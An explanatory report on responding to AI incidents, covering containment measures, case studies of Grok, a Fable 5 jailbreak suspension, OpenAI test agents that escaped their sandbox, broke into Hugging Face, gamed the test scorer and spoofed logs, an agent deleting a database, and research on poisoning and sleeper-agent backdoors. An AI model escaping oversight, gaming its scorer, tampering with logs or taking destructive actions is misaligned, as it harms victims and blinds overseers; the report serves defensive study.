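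#### Rollback and withdrawal

Rolling back to an earlier version is attractive because the provider already knows a good deal about how that version behaves, but it works only if that version doesn't have the same fault. In a third hypothetical case, a model secretly takes over other users' requests to obtain more computing power. The developer withdraws the model and checks whether any older model could do the same before restoring it.

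Withdrawing a model completely cannot retrieve the answers it has already given. If a user has obtained a pathogen design from the model and circulated it, O'Brien and colleagues consider containment of that incident to have failed, even if the developer closes the user's account. Further restrictions may still stop other people from obtaining a similar design while the developer works on a lasting fix.

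#### Automatic triggers

Choosing a trigger for software that restricts access automatically is difficult. In the case of the model that takes over requests, the developer's software shuts off most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. At first about 15% of answers are nonsense, but only a tenth of those go directly to people who can mark them, so complaints about nonsense can cover at most 1.5% of all answers. If the developer measures the 3% against all answers, the software won't restrict access until the share of nonsense reaches 30%, and then only if everyone who can mark the nonsense does so. A trigger based on complaints should count only the answers that people see, or be set much lower.

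#### What providers have added since 2023

O'Brien and colleagues don't include changing the system prompt in their table of measures, and they mention rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to a newer model. Both have since become common early responses. Providers have also begun to combine filters with fallbacks, sending a blocked request to an older model instead of refusing it.

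### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when X users tag "@grok" in a post. In May 2025, it repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and published the prompt afterwards.

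In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The times below are Pacific time.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend of 4 July | xAI added an instruction to the published prompt not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | – |
| 7 July, about 11pm | A software update added a set of old instructions | – |
| 8 July, morning | Staff noticed bad replies and began to investigate | – |
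| 8 July, about 3:13pm | xAI disabled Grok's replies on X | Disabling a feature |
| 8 July, night | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line; Grok replied only with images | System-prompt change; disabling a feature |
| By 9 July | xAI announced a check for hate speech before Grok posts, and was deleting posts | Output filter, plus clean-up |
| 11 July, night | xAI apologised and published its account of the cause | – |
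| By 15 July | xAI changed the prompts of the new Grok 4 after further problems | System-prompt change |

#### xAI's explanation

xAI's statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces in full, attributes the failure to software that prepares the bot's input, not to the language model. An update on 7 July caused this software to add outdated instructions. Staff then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the input to see which ones change the behaviour. They blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to echo it.

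Publishing the prompt in May would not have exposed this fault if the extra lines entered by a different route, as the statement implies. Responders need a record of the complete text that reached the model, including anything other software added.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete because it doesn't discuss earlier changes to Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) dates the "politically incorrect" instruction to the holiday weekend, before the faulty update. On the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported complaints about the new prompt, which also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that night.

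According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's behaviour with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had suggested something similar before xAI published its account. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, she calls filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" and says a proper fix would probably require retraining.

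The two explanations are compatible. The old instructions could have triggered the posts while training made the model easy to trigger. In that case, deleting the instructions contained the failure without removing its whole cause. xAI tested the fix by simulating the threads that had produced the bad replies, but this mainly shows that Grok no longer failed in those threads.

#### Sixteen hours

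The faulty update was live for 16 hours, and disabling the bot's replies ended the exposure. Staff noticed the problem in the morning, so they knew about it for at least three of those hours. In its statement, xAI gives "increased abusive usage" as the reason for disabling the bot but doesn't explain why it didn't do so sooner. xAI says that no other service using its models was affected, so disabling the replies caused relatively little disruption, and it was easy to reverse. Staff could have disabled the replies first and looked for the faulty lines afterwards.

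The replies were public, so xAI also had to delete them. PBS's *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports that xAI was doing so on 9 July. Some were still accessible when The Decoder published *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update*.

The publicity then caused another failure. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompts again. Turning off web search would have been a more reliable short-term measure, but Grok would have lost access to current news, one of the main things people use it for on X.

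### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A much larger withdrawal happened in June 2026, without any reported harm beforehand. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own employees.

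The government had asked for a restriction on one group of users, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider can restrict access by nationality, age or profession only if it has already collected that information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such checks would make a future restriction narrower but would reduce the privacy of everyone checked.

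#### The reason for the order

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so this account of the reason for the order comes mainly from Anthropic, which objected to the order.

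Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company later found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code. If so, the suspension removed very little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the report could repeat most of the tests.

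#### The way back

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that the US Commerce Department then lifted the restrictions. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, about 19 days after the suspension, and the company planned to restore it on other firms' cloud platforms as soon as it could.

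The mildest containment measure therefore replaced the most severe one. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. This makes mistaken blocks less annoying, so the provider can keep a stricter filter than users would otherwise tolerate.

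The company also proposed a scoring system for jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it.

These scores would help a provider choose a response in proportion to the danger. A weak jailbreak that works for one task might need only a better filter, while one already in use against power grids would justify immediate emergency measures. The proposal doesn't yet specify which response fits each score, and it covers only jailbreaks, so Grok's posts would need a different scale.

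### Why providers hesitate

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016, after it posted racist messages, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days in 2022 because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to depend on them.

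Users can come to depend on a model quickly. Fable 5 had been available for three days when Vercel announced, in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, that it didn't know if or when developers using its service would regain access to the model. Those developers could switch to other Anthropic models, which still worked. But for a hospital or an energy company that had built a process around one model, a sudden withdrawal could be more dangerous than the original fault.

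Contracts add to the pressure, because a provider may owe refunds or credits if it misses a guaranteed level of uptime or a deadline for resolving incidents. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that give the provider the right to restrict a model and that make exceptions to the uptime guarantee for emergencies. They also recommend that providers agree on fallbacks in advance and contact safety-critical customers first. These are sensible, fairly cheap precautions that a company can take on its own.

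Competition is harder to deal with. Customers who lose access may move to a rival with lower standards, and the cautious company may not get them back. O'Brien and colleagues suggest regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to reduce this disadvantage. The case for withdrawing a model despite the lost customers is strongest when only that model has the fault, since withdrawal then removes the harm. The case is weaker when rival models can do the same damage, as Anthropic claimed about the jailbreak, because attackers can move to those models as easily as customers can.

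### What a deployer can do

A deployer can take most containment measures within its own product. For example, a retailer whose assistant gets the refund policy wrong can filter refund promises out of the assistant's replies, edit its system prompt, withdraw its refund tool or send customers to staff. The retailer can't retrain the model, change the provider's safeguards or protect customers of other shops that use the same model.

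A deployer can also lose access to the model through no fault of its own. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* recommends that firms avoid letting anything critical depend on a single model. A deployer that has tested a second provider's model in advance can switch to it without the first provider's help.

Providers and deployers still have few shared procedures for handling a deployed model that misbehaves. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities. The proposed playbooks would account for AI supply chains and the different ways companies deploy models. Several of the paper's authors work for AI security firms, though RAND had independent reviewers check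 the paper for bias.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

Every containment measure available to a provider depends on the model running on computers the provider controls. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

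If a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer can remove the official download, publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask companies that host the model to stop. But existing copies will continue to work, and their owners can remove any filter or system prompt that came with them. Some users may never hear about the corrected version, and malicious users have no reason to install it.

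A theft or leak can put a closed model in the same position. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose carefully which business partners receive the weights. An uncontrolled model can also make another model harder to contain. In their hypothetical case about dangerous biological information, attackers use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat a more capable model's filters, and the developer of the more capable model then has to withdraw it.

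Open weights give a deployer more control over its system. A company that runs its own copy can keep every earlier version, retrain the model and decide when to switch it off, and no provider can withdraw it overnight. After the Fable 5 suspension, some companies may see this as a good reason to use open models, but they would also take on work a provider normally does, including watching for faults and installing corrections.

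## Containing AI agents that have already acted in outside systems

An operator can switch off an agent without outside help, but this does not undo what the agent has already done. It may have placed an order, copied a file or opened an account on someone else's server, where the operator has no right to make changes and may not know that anything happened. Limiting the damage there depends on the owners of the affected systems, who may not act until someone tells them.

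### The order of work

Suppose the retailer gives an agent the job of restocking its warehouse, with a payment account, an email address and logins for several suppliers' websites. One evening the agent starts placing absurd orders. The response has roughly six steps:

1. Stop the agent, and pause others that share its model, instructions or tools, because they may be about to do the same thing.
2. Revoke its credentials, including any that it found or created for itself.
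3. Find anything it left running, such as a standing order, a scheduled job, a new account or a message that another agent might follow.
4. Preserve the evidence of what it did and why.
5. Notify the owners of every system it affected, including those it only passed through.
6. Undo as much as possible, with the owners' agreement.

In practice, these steps overlap. Agents often run in sandboxes that are deleted when a task ends, so the first step can destroy evidence unless the team freezes the sandbox instead. If the agent has obtained a supplier's password, the team can't wait for a full investigation before notifying the supplier, because only the supplier can cancel the password.

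Disconnecting an AI agent's server, the usual first step against an intruder, would not cancel a standing order the agent had placed on a supplier's website. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop wanted containment to target the agent's permissions instead.

The retailer can cancel orders through its own account. But if the agent broke into a supplier's server, the retailer shouldn't go back in to delete the files the agent left. That would be a second intrusion, and it could destroy evidence the supplier needs.

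### What responders can undo

The damage from the restocking agent falls into three groups:

| Kind of action | Example | What responders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent orders 5,000 kettles instead of 50, and the supplier has not shipped them | Cancel the order and check that the supplier's records agree |
| Compensable | The supplier has already printed the retailer's logo on the kettles | Pay for the wasted work |
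| Irreversible | The agent emails customers' home addresses to the supplier | Ask the supplier to delete them and warn the customers |

An action can move down this table without anyone noticing. The kettle order is reversible until the supplier starts printing, so a phone call that evening could save the retailer a lot of money. Reversibility also depends on system design. Deleting a database is reversible if there is a backup that the agent's credentials can't reach, and otherwise it probably isn't.

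### The Key Practices on evidence and shutdown

The October 2026 Key Practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover control incidents, in which an agent's uninstructed actions compromise the operator's limits or oversight. National Law Review lists what operators should keep, as far as an investigation needs it:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the environments in which the agents ran
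- logs from the sandboxes and the network
- actions and tool calls that the controls rejected.

Rejected actions can show what an agent was trying to do before it found a way that worked, and which other agents were trying the same thing, but they are easy to overlook because they did no harm. The logs should be timestamped, tamper-resistant, and detailed enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. People should verify the key facts, and the agencies want models from outside the agent's family to cross-check them. That seems wise, since a model closely related to the faulty one might misread the evidence in the same way.

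Operators should stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and check whether those agents took part in the incident or got past the same controls. They should also revoke every credential the agent accessed, rebuild compromised environments, and close any route back in, such as a hidden communication channel. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise resolving any conflict with privacy and data-retention rules before an incident.

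### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with its usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then searched for material that would help them with the tests, and some broke into Hugging Face.

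#### The first repair left the agents running

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to the security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after the package service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, saved a copy of its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the known flaw. The tests restarted on 7 July, and early the next day agents got back on the internet by a different route.

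This would have been a reasonable response to a hacked server, because responders usually can't reach the attacker and the best they can do is repair the machine and shut the attacker out. Here the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and the company restarted them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders responding in July didn't know about the board or how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

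#### Who found the attack, and who found its source

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it still didn't know whose agents were responsible.

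| Date in July 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Tests continue | Agents break into production systems |
| 13 July | Tests continue | Cuts off the agents' access, according to Dubach's blog |
| 16 July | – | Discloses the attack, source unknown |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data | – |
| 19 July | Receives an alert about its own systems; begins stopping the tests | – |
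| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and makes contact | Says that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Discloses its involvement | – |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the customer enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim of an attack that its own agents had carried out.

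Evidence that responders had kept showed OpenAI and Hugging Face that they were investigating the same attack. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files they preserved from that account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigation had also found the same account, along with the internet name of OpenAI's package service. If OpenAI had deleted the files without keeping copies, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

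Hugging Face had protected itself without knowing the source, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. They kept running for about six days after Hugging Face cut them off, and turned to OpenAI's internal systems. Containing the agents at one victim may therefore do little to protect the next target.

#### Stopping the agents

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys, took full control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the tests.

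Responders then removed what the agents had built. They deleted 22 administrator accounts, shut down six groups of running programs and disabled 311 folders the agents had used for messages. They also worked to preserve and remove the files at Organization 1 and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

Files that an agent leaves behind can be dangerous even when they aren't running. On 19 July, agents using a different model found key material and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. A search for leftovers therefore has to cover stored notes and keys as well as live accounts and programs.

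OpenAI took longer to find every similar agent. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family involved and locked away the weights, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint still in light use. It had also halted training of the main model and its derivatives. An instruction to "pause similar agents" is hard to carry out without a list of them, which is a practical reason to keep lineage records.

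OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are to pause the activity. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the passwords. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the company improved its monitoring using lessons from the same incident.

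#### Evidence from agents that cheat

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents worked for days to make the test's scorer accept cheated answers and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

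Investigators therefore need to compare an agent's transcript with records that the agent couldn't alter, which may belong to the victim. In this case, Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events, so both companies could benefit from exchanging timelines and logs, as the Key Practices recommend.

When Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to analyse the events, the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The company instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own servers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials to other companies. Security teams could prepare for such refusals by testing an open-weight model on their own servers before an incident.

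#### What nobody could take back

Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its machines, but it couldn't undo the agents' copying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they also accessed five customer datasets apparently connected with the security tests. One agent also copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face could remove the public copy, but not any copy that a visitor had already downloaded.

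The stolen files on OpenAI's systems were a different problem because they were both evidence and someone else's property. Deleting them immediately would protect Hugging Face's secrets but make the attack harder to reconstruct. A sensible compromise is to restrict access to the files, let their owner inspect them, and agree on a deletion date.

#### The legal risk of coming forward

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Schneier asks why the US isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet.

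The threat of prosecution gives companies a good reason to control their agents, but it could also make them slower to notify victims. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when the attack was already public and Hugging Face was looking for the culprit. It took at least 29 days to notify Australia about the Medicare portal incident, which nobody else had noticed. Two cases don't establish why the timing differed, but a firm deadline for notifying victims would give companies less room to weigh their own legal risk first.

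### The package that ran on 15 systems

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during its security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5; the third was an internal model. According to TechRadar, Anthropic mainly blamed faults in the harness and in how people ran the tests. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

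In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 produced a malicious package that reached PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python software. The package ran on 15 systems, including one belonging to a security vendor.

Stopping the agent does not contain a package like this. The package can keep spreading as long as people can download it, even if the test finished long ago. Removing it from the library prevents new installations but leaves it on machines that already have it. The owners of those machines have to delete it, check what it did, and replace any passwords it could have read. The operator may not know who they are, because people can install public packages anonymously. In that case, the operator needs the library's help or a public warning precise enough for owners to recognise the package on their machines.

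The operator can help most by handing over the package's code and the agent's transcript, which would let the affected organisations look for particular changes instead of rebuilding everything as a precaution. A full rebuild will sometimes be safer, especially if the only description of the package is the agent's own.

### PocketOS and the problem of speed

People had several opportunities to intervene in the attack on Hugging Face because it lasted for days. But the agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in seconds, so even OpenAI's new 30-minute target would have been too slow.

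Measures that take effect before the deletion work better for this kind of failure. PocketOS could have refused the agent permission to delete a database, required a person to confirm the command, or kept backups under separate credentials. A hosting service can also delay permanent deletion, which gives people time to respond without slowing the agent. If the service hides a deleted database for seven days before erasing it, a team that notices the mistake the next morning can still restore everything.

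Delaying an agent's actions won't work in every case. A company can hold a large payment for an hour, and perhaps an email for a minute, but a customer service agent that waited an hour before each reply would be useless. As soon as an agent posts a file on someone else's website, the file is outside the operator's control. Where delay isn't practical, software may have to respond to an incident without waiting for a person.

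### AIR: incident response inside the agent

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built AIR, a system that carries out the incident response lifecycle while an agent works, and tested it on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5. Each AIR rule has a trigger, which names the tool that activates the rule; a check, which describes an incident in ordinary language; and a remedy, which specifies what the agent should do about the incident.

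In their example, an agent runs code that copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. AIR responds as follows:

1. After the code runs, AIR activates every rule that applies to that tool.
2. The agent compares the state of its environment and its recent actions with the rule's description, and concludes that it has exposed the file.
3. It deletes the copy and confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed.
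4. AIR ends the original task.
5. The agent writes a new rule, which blocks future plans to copy files from system folders into users' folders.

The first set of rules detects harm that has already happened, while the new rule checks the agent's plans before it acts on them. Xiao and colleagues count this last step as eradication, but it changes only the controls around the model, not its weights, so whatever made the agent choose the action is still there.

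#### Results for three kinds of agent

Xiao and colleagues tested agents that write and run code, agents that do household tasks in a simulated environment, and agents that use a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks from published test sets and counted an incident only when an agent did the harmful thing. People judged whether the response to an incident had worked. The table totals the results across all risk categories.

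| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of 122 counted | 535 (94%) |
| Household | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

AIR raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, although the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons. Zero false alarms in 85 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, a company running 10,000 safe tasks a day would have about 350 stopped by mistake. The results include no false-alarm test for the code agent.

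The rules also slowed safe tasks by 44% for the household agent and 40% for the browser agent. Xiao and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel on a smaller model, or using a simple filter to skip them for harmless steps.

#### What the repair figures leave out

The perfect repair score for code agents covers only a fifth of their incidents. Xiao and colleagues treated the other 445 as irreversible and didn't score repairs for them. These include posting sensitive files online, deleting them, and writing code with a faulty search pattern, though someone could presumably correct the code. The score therefore shows that the agent could clean up the incidents that seemed reversible, in an environment it controlled. The evaluation didn't test whether an agent could repair damage in another organisation's system with the owner's consent.

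People also wrote the rules to match the risk categories in the test sets, so the results mainly cover failures that people had expected. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection rates ranged from 85% to 96%, but some of its remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file that had no copy. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check such rules before relying on them.

AIR also depends on the agent to recognise and repair its own mistake. That may be acceptable when the agent has followed a bad instruction, as in these tests, but it is much less reassuring for agents like those at OpenAI, which tried to tamper with logs and kept going after recognising that an action might be unauthorised. Xiao and colleagues propose sending cases to a person or a separate checker when the agent reports low confidence, but an agent can be confidently wrong. A separate monitor, with its own credentials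 and a switch that the agent can't reach, would be better in those cases.

#### Fast enough for some failures

AIR took 7 to 12 seconds on average to identify an incident, depending on the type of agent, and another 11 to 26 seconds to respond. That would have been fast enough for most of the Hugging Face attack. According to Willison, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from controlling one program there to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. An automatic shutdown early in that period would have prevented most of the damage, if something outside the agents had triggered it.

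AIR would have acted too late to save PocketOS's database, because it checks an action only after the agent has finished it. In the code agent's tests, AIR detected all eight deletions of sensitive files but restored none of the files. Its new rules then prevented all eight deletions from happening again. Those rules could protect other agents that use them, but the first victim would still need a backup to recover its data.

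Automatic response is most useful against harm that builds up over several steps, while single destructive actions need permission limits or a delay. Operators can safely automate stopping an agent and revoking the credentials they issued to it, as long as someone has tested what else those actions would interrupt. Repairs in outside systems should usually wait for a person, because software that misidentifies the source of an attack could damage an innocent company's data.

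## Removing poisoned data and compromised models

AIR's new rules leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas eradication in ordinary security work removes the cause of the incident. Whether responders can remove the cause from an AI system depends mostly on where the fault is. They can find and delete a bad sentence in a prompt, but a behaviour learned in training exists only as a pattern in the model's weights, which also produce all its useful behaviour.

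### Prompts, documents and memory

A bad system prompt is the easiest case. The team restores the previous version, then compares the complete text reaching the model with the approved text, because other software may add instructions, as it did with Grok. If the two match, the bad instruction is gone. The team should also end any conversation that began under the bad prompt, and test the product's answers in case something else caused the failure.

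A poisoned document in a retrieval store takes more work to remove because the software usually splits documents into passages and stores each one separately. A single page may have left dozens of entries. The team has to delete all of them, rebuild the embeddings and remove the original page. It can then rerun the questions that used to bring up the page and check which passages come up now. If nobody knows which document caused the failure, responders can rerun the question, leaving out a different retrieved passage each time.

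A document may also have false tags even if its text is fine. One of the Coalition for Secure AI's sample playbooks covers false tags that an attacker attaches to stored items to affect what the system retrieves. A team that checked only the text would miss them.

Agent memory is even harder to clean because a bad entry can lead to others. An agent that relied on a false note may have saved conclusions from it in different words, which a search for the original text won't find. The safest remedy is to restore a copy of the memory from before the bad entry, but the agent then loses everything useful it has saved since. If each entry records which earlier entries the agent was using when it wrote it, the team can delete only the false note and the entries that trace back to it.

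Bad text can also get into the weights later. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that user inputs may become training data, and wants developers to be able to track where those inputs go. A model fine-tuned on the retailer's support chats could repeat the false refund promises in them months after the team deleted the page that caused them, so the team should also remove those chats from any dataset waiting for training.

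### Adapters and fine-tunes

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights, so removing a compromised adapter can be as simple as deleting a file. Some developers merge the adapter into the model to make it run faster, and they then need a separate copy of the original model to restore. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the model's own weights, so the developer has to discard the fine-tuned model, return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning on cleaned data.

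In both cases, the developer replaces the faulty weights instead of repairing them, much like wiping a disk and reinstalling from a clean image. A matching hash shows that the base model is the one the developer started with. If the bad behaviour disappears when the base model runs alone, the adapter or fine-tune was probably responsible. If the behaviour remains, the fault was already in the base model, and the developer may have bought or downloaded it that way.

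### How little poison it takes

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page might therefore influence a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need.

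Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These were meant to plant a backdoor, so that the model would write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

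The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

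The result is for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish, which is easy to teach and does little harm. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

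Even so, the study suggests that a team is very unlikely to find the poison by reading samples of the data. If documents in the largest training set averaged 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the set would hold about 260 million documents. A team that read a million of them at random would expect to find one poisoned document.

Diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't seem to help much either. When Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A developer who repeats a fine-tune therefore has to remove the bad examples rather than rely on adding good ones.

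Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an approach. That is a good reason to screen data before training. By the time of an incident, the model has already learned from the poisoned documents, and deleting them from the archive does not change its weights.

### Can more training remove a planted behaviour?

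The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. This included adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Some of the backdoors survived. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding by saying that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using material from incidents in adversarial training. A team that does this should check afterwards that the behaviour hasn't just become harder to find.

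Later experiments give a more mixed picture.

#### Ordinary further training

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) studied programming agents with a backdoor that made them send a file of credentials to an outside address. The researchers trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning them on successful programming work and then using reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of triggered tests in which the agent still tried to send the file.

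| Model size (parameters) | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a change of one percentage point is not meaningful. But an agent that leaks credentials in 7% of triggered cases is still compromised, because an attacker can try again. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate further for the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it. The rate also rose and fell during fine-tuning, so a single low result is not enough reason to stop.

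An attacker can also prepare a model to withstand later training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

These models may be easier to spot than a real attacker's. Planting the backdoor cut the largest model's success rate on 300 software tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a customer who compared it with the original would probably have questioned the drop.

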